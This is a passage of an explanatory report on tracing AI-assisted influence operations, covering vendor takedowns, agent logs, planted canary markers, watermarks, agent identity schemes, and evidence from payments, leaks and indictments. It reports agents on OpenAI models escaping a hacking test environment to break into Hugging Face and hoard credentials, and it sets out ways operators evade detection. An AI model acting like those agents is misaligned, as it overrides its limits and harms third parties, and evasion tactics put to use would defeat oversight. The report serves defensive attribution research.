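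| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Likely a team at a private Chinese technology company | Likely provincial-level government clients | OpenAI named neither the company nor the clients |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Likely based in China | Work likely in line with the Communist Party's interests | Which institution, if any, employed the users |
| "Dark Clark" | Apparently based in Russia, with signs of a link to an organisation called Politology or La Compania | Unknown superiors | No firm attribution to any group |
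| "Bogus Bylines" | Apparently a commercial, for-hire actor in Iran | Unknown | The identity of both the actor and any client |

According to Antoniuk, reports have described Politology as a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late Russian oligarch associated with the Internet Research Agency. Even with the operators' messages to their superiors, OpenAI could not firmly identify the organisation, perhaps because people who report to the same boss every week rarely need to name the boss.

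Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill told NPR that the Russian operators had wanted AI to save them work and that "it helped get them caught". If operators learn from these published cases, they may stop using hosted chatbots for such paperwork.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic found the same actor

In 2024, OpenAI banned a group of customers who used its programming interface to write comments for X and Facebook. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) reported that many of the comments praised Azerbaijan or defended its human rights record. The rest covered so many subjects that OpenAI thought the operation might be commercial. The next year, Anthropic exposed the influence-for-hire service that used Claude to run more than 100 accounts. In October 2025, OpenAI said the service was linked to the actor behind "A2Z".

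OpenAI said that Anthropic's detailed public report had let it connect the two operations, but did not explain in its own report which details matched. Both operations posted comments on X and Facebook and seemed to have several clients, but many other influence-for-hire services would fit that description. OpenAI probably relied on a more specific detail that it could look up in its older records, such as account names, though this is a guess.

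The link shows that the actor either continued after OpenAI's ban or had already been using Claude as well. It also adds some support to the idea that the operation was commercial. OpenAI reached that tentative view from its own records before Anthropic published, so the two companies' assessments were more independent than those of a platform and a research team working from the platform's tip. Neither company named the operator in its report.

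Investigators can also connect a vendor's records to evidence from outside the AI industry. In a hacking case from the same October 2025 report, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's investigation of the pro-Russian articles in Africa began with a lead from Meta. A lead like that narrows the search to a few customers. Without one, an investigator has to search all of the vendor's logs and pick those customers out from many people with similar requests.

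### What the logs leave out

Most of an influence operator's requests look ordinary. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating text, modifying code and creating a website, that could be harmless or part of an operation. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single requests. A novelist inventing characters or an agency writing for several brands could also produce text for many personas, so investigators need evidence of how the text was used.

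Outsiders can check only some of this evidence. OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the "Bogus Bylines" articles, but reporters identified some of them, including Middle East Monitor. NBC News found at least 21 articles there by four of the fake authors, according to NPR. Readers can see that these articles exist, but they depend on OpenAI for evidence that the same group of ChatGPT users worked on them.

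Companies also choose which cases to publish. They might hold one back because the evidence is weak, because the police are still investigating or because it would embarrass an important customer, and outsiders cannot tell which. The published cases are not limited to rivals of the United States. Anthropic has exposed a campaign that it linked to UAE officials, and OpenAI has exposed the Israeli firm Stoic. But a company can have an interest in the subject of a campaign it exposes. OpenAI depends on data centres, and linking criticism of them to Chinese operators could make genuine critics look suspicious. In its June report, OpenAI did acknowledge that the campaign exploited existing public concerns, and it found no evidence that the content had spread much beyond the operators' own accounts.

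When an operator uses models from several companies, each company's logs record only part of the work. The ChatGPT user who wrote the pro-Russian articles for Africa also asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini, and used ChatGPT to modify a picture that Gemini had apparently made. The "Stop News" operators used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the campaign went ahead and apparently still used AI-generated cartoons.

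If operators run open-weight models on their own hardware, investigators have no vendor logs to search. According to the status reports on "cyber special operations", teams in one province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI learned of the effort because one person used ChatGPT to edit the reports. If that person had used a local model instead, OpenAI might have found nothing.

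An open-weight model can also run on a company's servers, and that company may keep its own records. Investigators would then need the company's cooperation, which could be hard to get if it is in a country that supports the operation.

### Do agents leave better evidence?

An agent has to send the model whatever information each step requires, while a person using a chatbot chooses what to tell it. If agents ran 300 personas that each posted 20 times a day, and each post took five calls to the model, the vendor would receive 30,000 calls a day, many of them containing the same campaign instructions. A person who requested the same 6,000 posts in batches of seven would send fewer than 900 prompts and might never explain what the posts were for.

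Agent logs could also provide what was missing from the "Fish Food" evidence, where OpenAI could see that a user had generated tweets but not how six accounts came to post them. If an agent posts through its own tools, the vendor's log may include the command to publish, the name of the account and the platform's confirmation. That would be much stronger evidence that one operator controlled the accounts. But in some set-ups the model only writes the text and separate software posts it, so the log would look much like a series of ordinary writing requests.

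Splitting the work among several customer accounts would not necessarily hide the connection either. If 20 accounts used the same long instruction file, the file would link them, as the shared playbook linked the users of the "Viktor" platform. Operators could reword the file for each account, but they would then have to maintain many versions of it.

Agents may reveal less about the sponsor. The best clues in OpenAI's cases came from people preparing reports for their superiors, but an agent can run personas without being told who is paying, and the operator can write the reports elsewhere. But operators may also automate their paperwork. The "Deadshot" agent's master file named the UAE officials who were supposed to receive its work, presumably because the agent was helping to prepare it. Too few cases are public to say which is more typical.

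All of this applies only to agents that use a hosted model. An operator who chooses an open-weight model to turn off its safeguards may also avoid vendor logs, even if that was not the goal.

When an agent uses a hosted model, the model's vendor receives the web pages and replies that the agent's software passes to the model. An investigator could put a distinctive marker where the agent is likely to read it, and the vendor could then search its logs for that marker.

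## Planted markers and identity systems for agents

A platform can watch an agent-run persona argue with its users for months without learning which AI company's customer is running it. The AI company has a record of the customer, but it can't see the platform and has no reason to pick that customer out of millions. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this the attribution gap in *Who Owns This Agent?* and propose closing it with planted markers called canaries.

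### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and the agents escaped the isolated test environment to look for the answers to their tasks.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an attack by an autonomous agent system that left more than 17,000 recorded events. After analysing them, the company still didn't know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight.

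OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data. According to a timeline OpenAI later published, a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an account on an outside storage service, and they alerted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. It had also found the same storage account and the host name of an OpenAI server.

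Together, these matches left little doubt that both companies were investigating the same agents. If the host name was recognisable, it might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but nothing in the attack gave Hugging Face a standard way to find out whom to contact.

Hugging Face could have planted a canary, a marker in a file the agents were likely to open, and asked AI companies to search for it. Even then, OpenAI would have found the marker only by searching the records of its own tests, but Chocron and colleagues designed their protocol around customer accounts.

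### How a marker search works

The protocol has six steps:

1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, receives a report about an agent and works out what the agent reads.
2. The authority picks markers at random from a prepared list, keeps the choice secret, and works them into a message, web page or file that the agent will read.
3. It notes when the agent read the content and adds a margin on either side for delays.
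4. It sends the markers and this time window to every participating vendor.
5. Each vendor checks all the sessions active in the window (a session is one conversation or one run of an agent) and ranks those whose input contains enough of the markers.
6. The vendor warns or suspends the customer itself, or passes the result to the authority through a legal process.

If the agent answers messages, the authority can send it the marker in a message. Otherwise the authority has to guess where the agent will go next and plant the marker there. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the marker, so the authority learns nothing but doesn't accuse anyone falsely.

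The simplest marker is a lexical canary, an exact piece of text such as the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to a customer-service agent. Six random letters and digits have about two billion possible combinations, so if the code appears in one customer's session just after the authority sent it, that session almost certainly received the message.

Even when nobody is trying to hide an exact code, a phone agent's speech recognition may mishear it, or a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising a page. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content that survive rewording. In a conversation, the authority's side might habitually concede a point and then reverse it, or give figures more precise than anyone needs. On a web page, the marker might be the page's purpose or layout. The vendor needs a trained classifier to find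 these markers, because a text search won't work.

### How often an innocent session matches

Plenty of people concede a point and then reverse it, so one such property identifies nobody. The authority therefore uses k properties at once, and the vendor reports a session only if it finds at least m of them. If each property occurs by chance in a share p of sessions, independently of the others, then

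chance of a false match = sum, for i from m to k, of C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i properties out of k. Suppose k is 9, m is 6 and p is 5 per cent. The largest term is 84 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95³, and the total is about one in 870,000. In a window with 10,000 sessions, the expected number of false matches is about 0.01.

Chocron and colleagues measured the real rate for the same k and m on 180,000 unmarked conversations. It was 0.20 per cent, or 20 false matches per 10,000 sessions, which is about 1,700 times higher. Some of the difference may come from the assumption of independence, since someone who cites regulations may also like precise figures. But most of it probably arises because 5 per cent was far too low. In the same test, 84 per cent of unmarked conversations contained at least six of the 30 properties on the full list. The average conversation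 therefore contained at least five, and the average property must have appeared in at least 17 per cent of conversations. At that rate, the formula predicts about 12 false matches per 10,000 sessions even if the properties are independent. (Chocron and colleagues give a rate of 0.5 per cent per property for some related results, but it can't apply to this one.)

They chose fairly common properties because an operator could easily spot and remove rare ones, but common properties also match more innocent sessions. With these settings, the vendor found 79 per cent of marked conversations, and a match has a likelihood ratio of about 400. That is strong evidence about a session that investigators already suspect. But a search of 10,000 sessions would also match about 20 innocent ones, and a search of a million would match about 2,000.

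A second round with newly chosen markers would usually eliminate all 20 false matches, if false matches in the two rounds were unrelated, because each would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of matching again. The right session would match both times in about 62 per cent of cases. In practice, some customers' conversations naturally contain many of the properties, so they would be more likely to match twice.

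### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of agent. For conversational agents, they had the open-weight model Qwen 2.5-7B write 200,000 twelve-turn chats. For web agents, they inserted markers into 10,000 real web pages and measured false matches on about 200,000 others. For hacking agents, they marked the pages of 15 deliberately vulnerable websites and had an agent running on Qwen 3.5-9B try to find hidden codes in them. The table shows how often the vendor's search would have found a marked item with five semantic markers.

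| Result | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers required | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Found, text unchanged | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rewording | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Found after rewriting aimed at the list of possible markers | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
| False matches on unmarked items | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The web results look best, but a false-match rate of 10.6 per cent would wrongly match more than 1,000 sessions in a window of 10,000. Requiring all five markers cuts that rate to 2.0 per cent but lowers detection to 86.3 per cent. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The hacking figures come from only 28 marked sessions and 150 unmarked ones. One model generated all the conversations, so they may be more alike than real customers' chats.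 Nobody has yet tried the search on a real vendor's logs.

Exact codes did better when the operator was not trying to remove them. The search recovered every code that the researchers put into a conversation or a server's response. Some ordinary web software lost the codes, especially when a language model extracted a page's text first. Each of the eight most durable visible markers still got through more than 60 per cent of the time.

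An operator who filters everything the agent reads can remove exact codes, and Chocron and colleagues accept that these markers offer no protection against a determined opponent. But filtering makes the agent less effective. The hacking agent solved 46 per cent of its tasks without a filter, 27 per cent with a general one and 9 per cent with one that looked specifically for markers. In conversations, rewriting aimed at the semantic markers more than doubled the length of messages and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers. An operator could instead drop every conversation that contained suspiciously many of the listed properties, but with the settings above this would also drop 84 per cent of ordinary conversations.

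This drawback is probably smaller for propaganda. A scammer's agent has to keep track of what the victim says, but a persona that replies with praise to every post about a minister doesn't need to get the names and numbers right.

### Marking what a persona reads

Chocron and colleagues suggest that platforms and forums could plant markers in threads that fake accounts read. They list possible forum markers, but their experiments did not include a forum or a network of personas.

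A marker in a public thread would show less than one in a private conversation, because many agents may read the thread, such as an AI assistant summarising it for someone or a search engine's agent indexing it. A match would show that a session had received the post, but not that the session was running a particular persona. A platform could avoid this problem by sending each suspected account a different code, for example in a private message.

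Suppose a platform suspects 40 accounts and sends each a different code. If a vendor finds 31 of the codes under one customer account, that is very strong evidence that those 31 accounts share either an operator or a service that runs agents for several customers. The vendor could often tell which by comparing the instructions in the sessions. This test doesn't require the accounts to do anything unusual, unlike asking a suspected bot for a recipe, and the operator may see only an ordinary message about a parcel.

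The vendor would also have to exclude bystanders. A real person who receives an odd message may paste it into a chatbot to ask whether it's a scam. That session would contain the code too, but not a persona file or commands to post on the platform.

The platform has to know roughly when the agent read the message. If the agent wakes every four hours, as many on Moltbook did, the time window will be hours long. That hardly matters for an exact code, but it would add many false matches for semantic markers.

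A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The account's software may never have passed the message to a model, or the operator may have filtered it out. The model may belong to a vendor that didn't take part, or run on the operator's own hardware. A person may also be running the account.

### Who could order a search

The closest known precedent in the United States, an investigation into child abuse sites on the dark web, involved no planted marker (Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*). In a chat, the sites' administrator told an undercover agent about some prompts to ChatGPT and the replies. The government then obtained a warrant for OpenAI to identify who had entered the prompts, and OpenAI apparently complied.

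Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, thought the 2025 warrant was narrow enough because nobody else was likely to have received the same long replies. But Pfefferkorn worried about later warrants that might ask for everyone who had entered a certain prompt. Such "reverse" warrants start with the data and look for a suspect, so they sweep in innocent people. A search for a random code would be at least as narrow as the 2025 warrant, but a search for sessions with six conversational habits would be much closer to what Pfefferkorn fears.

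In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), Pfefferkorn argued that US law already requires a warrant for prompts and replies. The Supreme Court has since held, in June 2026, that police carry out a search when they demand phone location records from a company (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). It left open whether the warrant in that case, which covered every phone near a robbed bank, was valid. Courts have yet to settle how the ruling applies to AI logs.

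Vendors would also need to change their rules, or at least interpret them more loosely. OpenAI (2026) releases the content of users' chats to US authorities only under a warrant or equivalent, and it requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". An authority uses a canary because it can't identify the account, although the 2025 case suggests OpenAI accepts a unique piece of text instead. OpenAI also tells users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law forbids it. Chocron and colleagues assume the operator won't learn of the request, so the police would probably need a court order to keep it secret.

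These rules apply to governments. Platforms and vendors already share leads, so a platform could pass its codes to a vendor, and the vendor could suspend the customer. That could disrupt the network without revealing the operator's name to the platform.

The most serious privacy objection is that a government could use the same method on its critics. It could send a marked message to an anonymous dissident whose AI assistant reads incoming mail, and the marker would appear in a vendor's logs under the dissident's account. Chocron and colleagues reply that vendors should accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they accept, and keep records for audit. The vendor also runs the search itself, so the authority sees nothing from unrelated sessions. These safeguards work only if the vendor can refuse a government's request.

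Pfefferkorn raises a more drastic possibility, that AI companies could store data in a form that makes such searches impossible. Google did this with location records after warrants like the one in the bank case grew to over a quarter of all the US warrants it received. An AI company that did the same would protect the dissident but lose much of its ability to find influence networks.

### Watermarks and other checks

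Other systems could give investigators some evidence without searching private sessions, but they answer different questions.

| System | What a positive result shows | What remains unknown | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | A session under a certain customer account received the marked text | Who is behind the customer account | Research proposal |
| Text watermark | A certain company's model probably wrote the text | Which customer asked for it | Vendors introducing it in the EU |
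| Agent identifier | The holder of a certain identifier acted | Whether the holder has others, or is a front | Early proposals |
| Signed web request | The request came from a certain company's agent | Usually, which customer sent the agent | Some agents sign their requests |
| Proof of personhood | A real person obtained the credential | Who writes the posts | Voluntary schemes |

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a vendor builds into its model's output. In the best-known design, before the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), software uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and nudges the model towards green. A detector uses the same rule to count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green ones, and only about one passage in 100 will contain 117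 or more. A 40-token reply would need 28 to meet the same standard, which is 70 per cent of its tokens instead of 58 per cent, so a short post needs a much stronger pattern to be detected.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 per cent of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1 per cent. On these figures, a positive result is about 80 times more likely if the text carries the watermark than if it doesn't. After someone changes a quarter of the words, the detector catches only 17 per cent.

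The EU's AI Act now requires companies to mark AI-generated text so that machines can recognise it. In August 2026, Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). OpenAI let API customers opt in to marking from October, with ChatGPT users in the EU to follow within weeks. Researchers will get access to OpenAI's detector first (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*). On 2 December, the duty began to apply to systems already on the market (Ball 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). But the EU's code of practice doesn't require a watermark on text under 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields. That is about 150 English words, so most social media posts are exempt.

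Chocron and colleagues point out that a watermark can show which model wrote a text but not which customer used the model. Vendors could in principle give every customer a different pattern, but they would then have to test each post against all of them. With a million customers and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, about 10,000 patterns would match by chance. Reducing that number would require much longer texts.

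Watermarks don't identify the customer, which also protects privacy. A watermark on a post is not evidence that the account is fake, since a real person may have used a chatbot to translate the post or correct its grammar.

### Identifiers for agents

An agent could carry an identifier, but some obvious candidates are not specific enough. For example, two agents built from the same release share a model hash, a short code computed from the model's files. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) therefore classes the hash as only a partial identifier and prefers cryptographically generated identifiers, which are unique without a central registry. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends persistent identifiers that distinguish individual copies of an agent, so that investigators can tell which copy did what.

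Unique identifiers don't show which personas share an operator. If anyone can generate one for free, an operator with 300 personas can give each its own, and they will look like 300 unrelated agents. Identifiers are evidence of common control only if somebody has checked who owns each one.

That requires a registry, which raises the objection that governments could track everyone who uses an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses a compromise for a national identity system in China. An agent could act anonymously in public, but a legal procedure could trace its actions to a responsible person. The paper argues that watching an agent isn't enough, because someone it harms would still have nobody to sue. It also acknowledges that the registered owner could be a "straw principal", a real person or company that isn't the one responsible. Influence operators already work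 through contractors and could easily register agents in a contractor's name. If the state that runs the registry also sponsors the network, the legal procedure is unlikely to help foreign investigators.

In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that identity systems for agents were still at an early stage and that it was too soon to say whether they would work at scale.

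Signed web requests are simpler and already in use. An agent's software attaches a digital signature to each request it sends to a website, and the site checks the signature against a public key that the agent's company has published. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. The site can be sure that the visitor is not an impostor and knows which company to contact about a problem, but that company would still have to look in its own records to identify the customer. Signing doesn't expose operators who build networks with other software, because they can leave their requests unsigned, and unsigned requests look like most other traffic.

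### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood instead has users show that they are human. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't signed up before, then gives them a single digital credential. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. A well-designed credential gives its holder a different pseudonym on every site, so a platform learns only that the account belongs to a person who has no other account there.

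If a platform required such a credential for every account, an operator with 300 personas would need credentials from 300 people, but the credentials would not show who wrote the posts. Employees of Chinese state companies who spread the "Wilson Edwards" story from their own accounts would have passed the check, and so would anyone who rented a credential to an operator and let an agent use the account.

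The main privacy objection is that people can't replace their irises if the data leaks. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data there in 2024. Critics also fear that an issuer and a platform could combine their records to identify anonymous users. Cryptography can address this by letting people prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. Another fear is that a government could refuse credentials to its opponents. Having several independent issuers would make that harder, but one person might then collect a credential from each issuer and run several personas.

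Even an imperfect credential requirement would force operators to leave more evidence outside the platform. To get 300 credentials, an operator would have to find and pay 300 people, and any of them could later tell investigators where the money came from.

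## Payments, company records, leaks and court cases

An operator who replaces staff with AI agents still has to get accounts, proxies and computing power from somebody. If the work is for a client, someone still has to agree a price, report results and collect the money. Banks, domain sellers and employers usually ask for a name, and even a false one gives investigators something to trace outside the platform, where they have the best chance of learning who the operator is and who is paying.

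### Budgets and bank accounts

In September 2017, Facebook announced that about 470 fake accounts and Pages had bought roughly 3,000 ads for about $100,000. It said the accounts were affiliated with one another and "likely operated out of Russia", according to infoDOCKET's *Statement by Facebook’s Head of Security on Russian Election Interference* (2017). In that statement, Facebook did not identify the operator beyond the likely country.

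Five months later, US prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, 13 people and two companies they referred to together as Concord. The US Justice Department's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* alleges that Yevgeny Prigozhin controlled Concord and that Concord was the agency's main source of money. By September 2016, the agency was sending Concord monthly budgets of more than 73 million roubles, or over $1.25 million. These budgets covered work aimed at Russians and other countries as well as the American personas.

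Concord allegedly recorded the payments as software support and spread them across about 14 bank accounts in the names of its affiliates. Azimut, another company that moved the money, listed Dzheykhun Aslanov as its general director. Aslanov also ran the department responsible for the American personas, so his name connected the company's records to the fake accounts.

Payments also linked the personas to offline events. On 4 June 2016, the operators used one invented American's email address to send press releases about a pro-Trump rally in New York. Twelve days later, they used the same address to obtain a bank account number to get past PayPal's identity checks. On 11 November, they obtained five more numbers with three other email addresses. On its own, a batch like that might show only that the buyers used the same seller. The address that also promoted a rally is better evidence of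 a single operator, because a seller of bank details has no reason to send press releases.

Prosecutors also quoted a private email from Irina Kaverzina, an employee who ran several American personas. A week after Facebook's announcement, she told a relative that "the FBI busted our activity (not a joke)" and described working with colleagues to cover their tracks. The email is more credible than a sales document because Kaverzina was not trying to win a contract, though employees can also boast to their families.

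### Orders inside a police unit

In April 2023, US prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad. According to the complaint, the officers belonged to a Beijing task force called the "912 Special Project Working Group". Its personas included "Julie Torres" of Madison, Wisconsin, who asked why one of the group's targets was not in jail.

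The posts alone suggested a type of operation but did not identify a police unit. A Graphika executive said the activity closely resembled that of other pro-Chinese operations, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Stars and Stripes (2023).

The U.S. Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* describes the documents that linked the accounts to their operator in the 912 case. Investigators obtained a guide that taught new members to create fake accounts with temporary email addresses and avoid appearing to flood a platform. They also found directions from the ministry to write articles and make videos on chosen themes. In May 2022, the group received an order to use the second anniversary of George Floyd's death to criticise American policing, and one of its accounts then posted repeatedly about him. Thousands of unconnected people would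 have posted about the anniversary, so the posts would be weak evidence without the order.

The group also tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without detection. Supervisors need some record of who runs which persona to do that, and an investigator who obtained it could link the personas and identify their operators at once.

China's foreign ministry rejected the charges as a manipulation of facts.

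### From an email domain to an RT employee

In July 2024, the US authorities acted against 968 accounts on X that they tied to RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The accounts, one of which had 23 followers, posed mostly as Americans. They posted videos of Vladimir Putin discussing Ukraine and Poland, as any genuine supporter of his might.

The investigation began with a tip. Another US agency told the FBI that two RT employees had set up a network of automated accounts. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* sets out how the FBI checked this:

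1. X provided the email addresses behind the suspect accounts, and many of them used unfamiliar domains.
2. The company that had sold the domains had a fake person on record as the buyer, who had connected through a VPN in Lithuania.
3. Someone had created a Google account associated with the domains from a Russian IP address. It listed a recovery email address, which listed another.
4. That last address dated from December 2015 and had a phone number attached, which belonged to one of the two RT employees.

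The last step is very strong evidence because the trail led to one of two people the tip had already named, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If it had ended at a stranger's phone, the FBI would still have had to work out whether the stranger mattered. The December 2015 date also makes a set-up less likely, since the operators only began buying infrastructure for the network in April 2022.

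But this evidence leads only to an employee. In *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, the U.S. Justice Department also says that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, ran a private organisation that used the network, with the Kremlin's approval and money. Talking Points Memo attributes the FSB and Kremlin claims to the unnamed agency, whose sources are not public. Readers can therefore have more confidence in the link to RT than in the link to the Kremlin.

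The operators used Meliorator, AI-assisted software that could create personas in bulk and imitate ordinary users' tone. Every account needed an email address, and the software relied on two domains to supply the addresses, a weakness that better writing would not have fixed. According to CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*, an FBI official expected that seizing the domains would stop the operators from registering new accounts with those addresses or receiving X's security codes.

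### The Social Design Agency's files

In the case of the Social Design Agency, one of the alleged operators of Doppelganger, leaked files confirmed a name that investigators already had. The EU sanctioned the company in July 2023, more than a year before journalists published its internal files. The 2.4-gigabyte leak included lists of employees, orders and social media accounts (Euromaidan Press, 2024). According to VSquare, the staff records listed "ideologists", eight commentators and a "bot farm operator".

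Leaked files need checking because a thief can alter them or add forgeries. An anonymous source told reporters that someone had hacked the agency, according to RFE/RL. European intelligence sources judged the data authentic, according to Ukrinform's *Putin’s troll factory leak exposes Russian campaign to undermine Ukraine, manipulate EU*, and VSquare found that it matched files the FBI had released. The match is strong evidence of authenticity if the FBI got its files another way. If both sets came from the same hacker, it shows only that neither copy was altered separately.

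Authentic files can still contain false claims, because a contractor has good reason to exaggerate its results to its client. The agency reported producing 33.9 million comments, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Leaked Kremlin files reveal efforts to sway 2024 EU elections*. It also claimed to have boosted far-right parties in the 2024 European Parliament elections.

A second leak, in May 2026, contained more information about the client. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes screenshots of work chats in which everyone used an alias. A leaked spreadsheet matched "Kristin Kiler" to Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the Russian presidential administration, and colleagues in the chats called Kiler "Sofia". Kiler seemed to oversee funding and wrote that the team was waiting for approval from "SVK", the initials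 of the administration's first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko. The spreadsheet and the chats come from the same leak, so a forger could have made them agree. But the EU had already sanctioned Zakharova in 2024 for working with the agency, which makes forgery less likely.

One file covers an operation in September 2025, when a group left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. It includes previously unpublished photographs of the heads, taken before the group distributed them, which someone forging the file from news reports would not have had. A Serbian court convicted three men over the incident and found that Russian intelligence structures had directed them. This finding supports Russian involvement, but the files point to the agency and the presidential administration, which are not intelligence services. Many of the files have no clear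 author, so the agency may have been reporting on somebody else's operation.

Leaks can make operators more careful. After the first leak, Zakharova asked why the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, had kept notes of closed meetings with officials. By June 2025, a colleague was reporting on physically disconnecting the webcams and microphones in office laptops.

The 2026 plans included an AI project to produce hundreds of videos for France across six social networks, and an AI-driven "knowledge base" for Germany that already held more than 200,000 pages. The agency was automating its content, but it still described its projects in documents that could leak.

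### Buying a test campaign

Reporters can also approach a seller by posing as customers. Between July and December 2022, journalists working with Forbidden Stories, a group that continues the work of threatened or murdered reporters, claimed to represent an African client. They had three online meetings with a man who called himself "Jorge" and one at his office in Israel. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) reports that he claimed to have more than 30,000 automated profiles and to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successfully. The journalists confirmed that fake accounts existed, but could not easily check his election record.

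To test the service, the journalists asked Jorge to promote a hashtag about the supposed death of Emmanuel, an emu who became famous online that summer. They followed the hashtag to other accounts, and those accounts to about 20 campaigns, including attacks on a British health agency and a defence of a Mexican official wanted for alleged kidnapping and torture. The hashtag worked much like a canary, except that the operator had to publish it. Emmanuel's real fans could also have used it, so an account's other activity mattered too.

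The test linked the accounts to the man selling the service. His name came from an email exchange that began in May 2015, when the head of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, asked colleagues for Jorge's surname. Brittany Kaiser, another executive, replied the next day that "Tal Hanan is CEO of Demoman International." Hanan denied any wrongdoing.

The journalists often could not identify the clients behind the campaigns. A French media consultant, who had worked on a television story that Jorge took credit for, told them that such deals pass through intermediaries "who do not themselves know who the final client is". In such deals, investigators would have to trace the payments through each intermediary.

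Test purchases should work just as well against agent-run networks, because customers will still want to see what they are paying for. But a seller may rent accounts from another supplier, so the person who takes the order may not run them. Reporters using this method also have to commission the activity they are investigating, which in this case was a false rumour about an emu.

### Late evidence that courts rarely test

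Most of these records became public years after the networks began.

| Case | Earliest known activity | When the records became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | 2014 | February 2018 | About 4 years |
| "912" group | 2016 | April 2023 | About 7 years |
| RT network | April 2022 | July 2024 | Just over 2 years |
| Social Design Agency | 2022 | September 2024 | About 2 years |
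| Team Jorge | 2017 | February 2023 | About 6 years |

A platform cannot wait that long to remove accounts, but the delay matters less for sanctions because the people involved may still be working. In May 2026, Britain sanctioned 49 of the Social Design Agency's staff, including writers and translators.

Charges seldom lead to a trial. None of the people charged in 2018 were in custody, and Russia does not extradite its citizens, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported. All 34 Chinese officers were at large when prosecutors announced the charges. The Concord companies came closest to a trial, but in March 2020, after two years, prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the case against them. Prosecutors argued that Concord had no presence in the United States and faced no meaningful punishment, Jurecic (2020) reported in *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm*.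 Hinck and Maurer (2020) asked whether the Justice Department was trying to overturn the findings of the investigation that had produced the charges. The motion gave practical reasons for dismissal and did not withdraw the allegations.

An indictment is therefore a detailed accusation that a defence lawyer with access to the full evidence may never challenge. Prosecutors still have more reason to be careful than the author of a sales brochure, because a defendant might appear in court. The Serbian convictions were possible because the men were within reach of a court. Operations that move offline need people to carry them out, and those people can be arrested and give evidence, although they may not know whom they are working for. One plan in the 2026 leak, to vandalise a statue of Charles de Gaulle, required the vandals to believe they were acting for Ukraine.

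### What a cheap network would leave behind

Sellers' asking prices are a poor guide to what a network costs to run, because they cover different kinds of work and include whatever profit the seller hoped to make. Jorge wanted about 6 million euros for one campaign in 2022. In a 2015 brochure, Hanan asked for $160,000 for eight weeks of research and preparation, plus $40,000 for travel.

A rough calculation shows what a model might cost someone who builds an agent-run network without a contractor. Jorge's associate said that one operator could handle 300 profiles. Suppose agents run that many personas and make 30,000 model calls a day, at 2,000 tokens per call and one dollar per million tokens. The model would then cost $60 a day, or $1,800 a month, about one seven-hundredth of the monthly budget that the Internet Research Agency sent to Concord. The prices are invented, and the comparison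 overstates the savings from using agents because the agency's budget paid for much more than 300 personas. But a bill of that size would look like that of many small software businesses.

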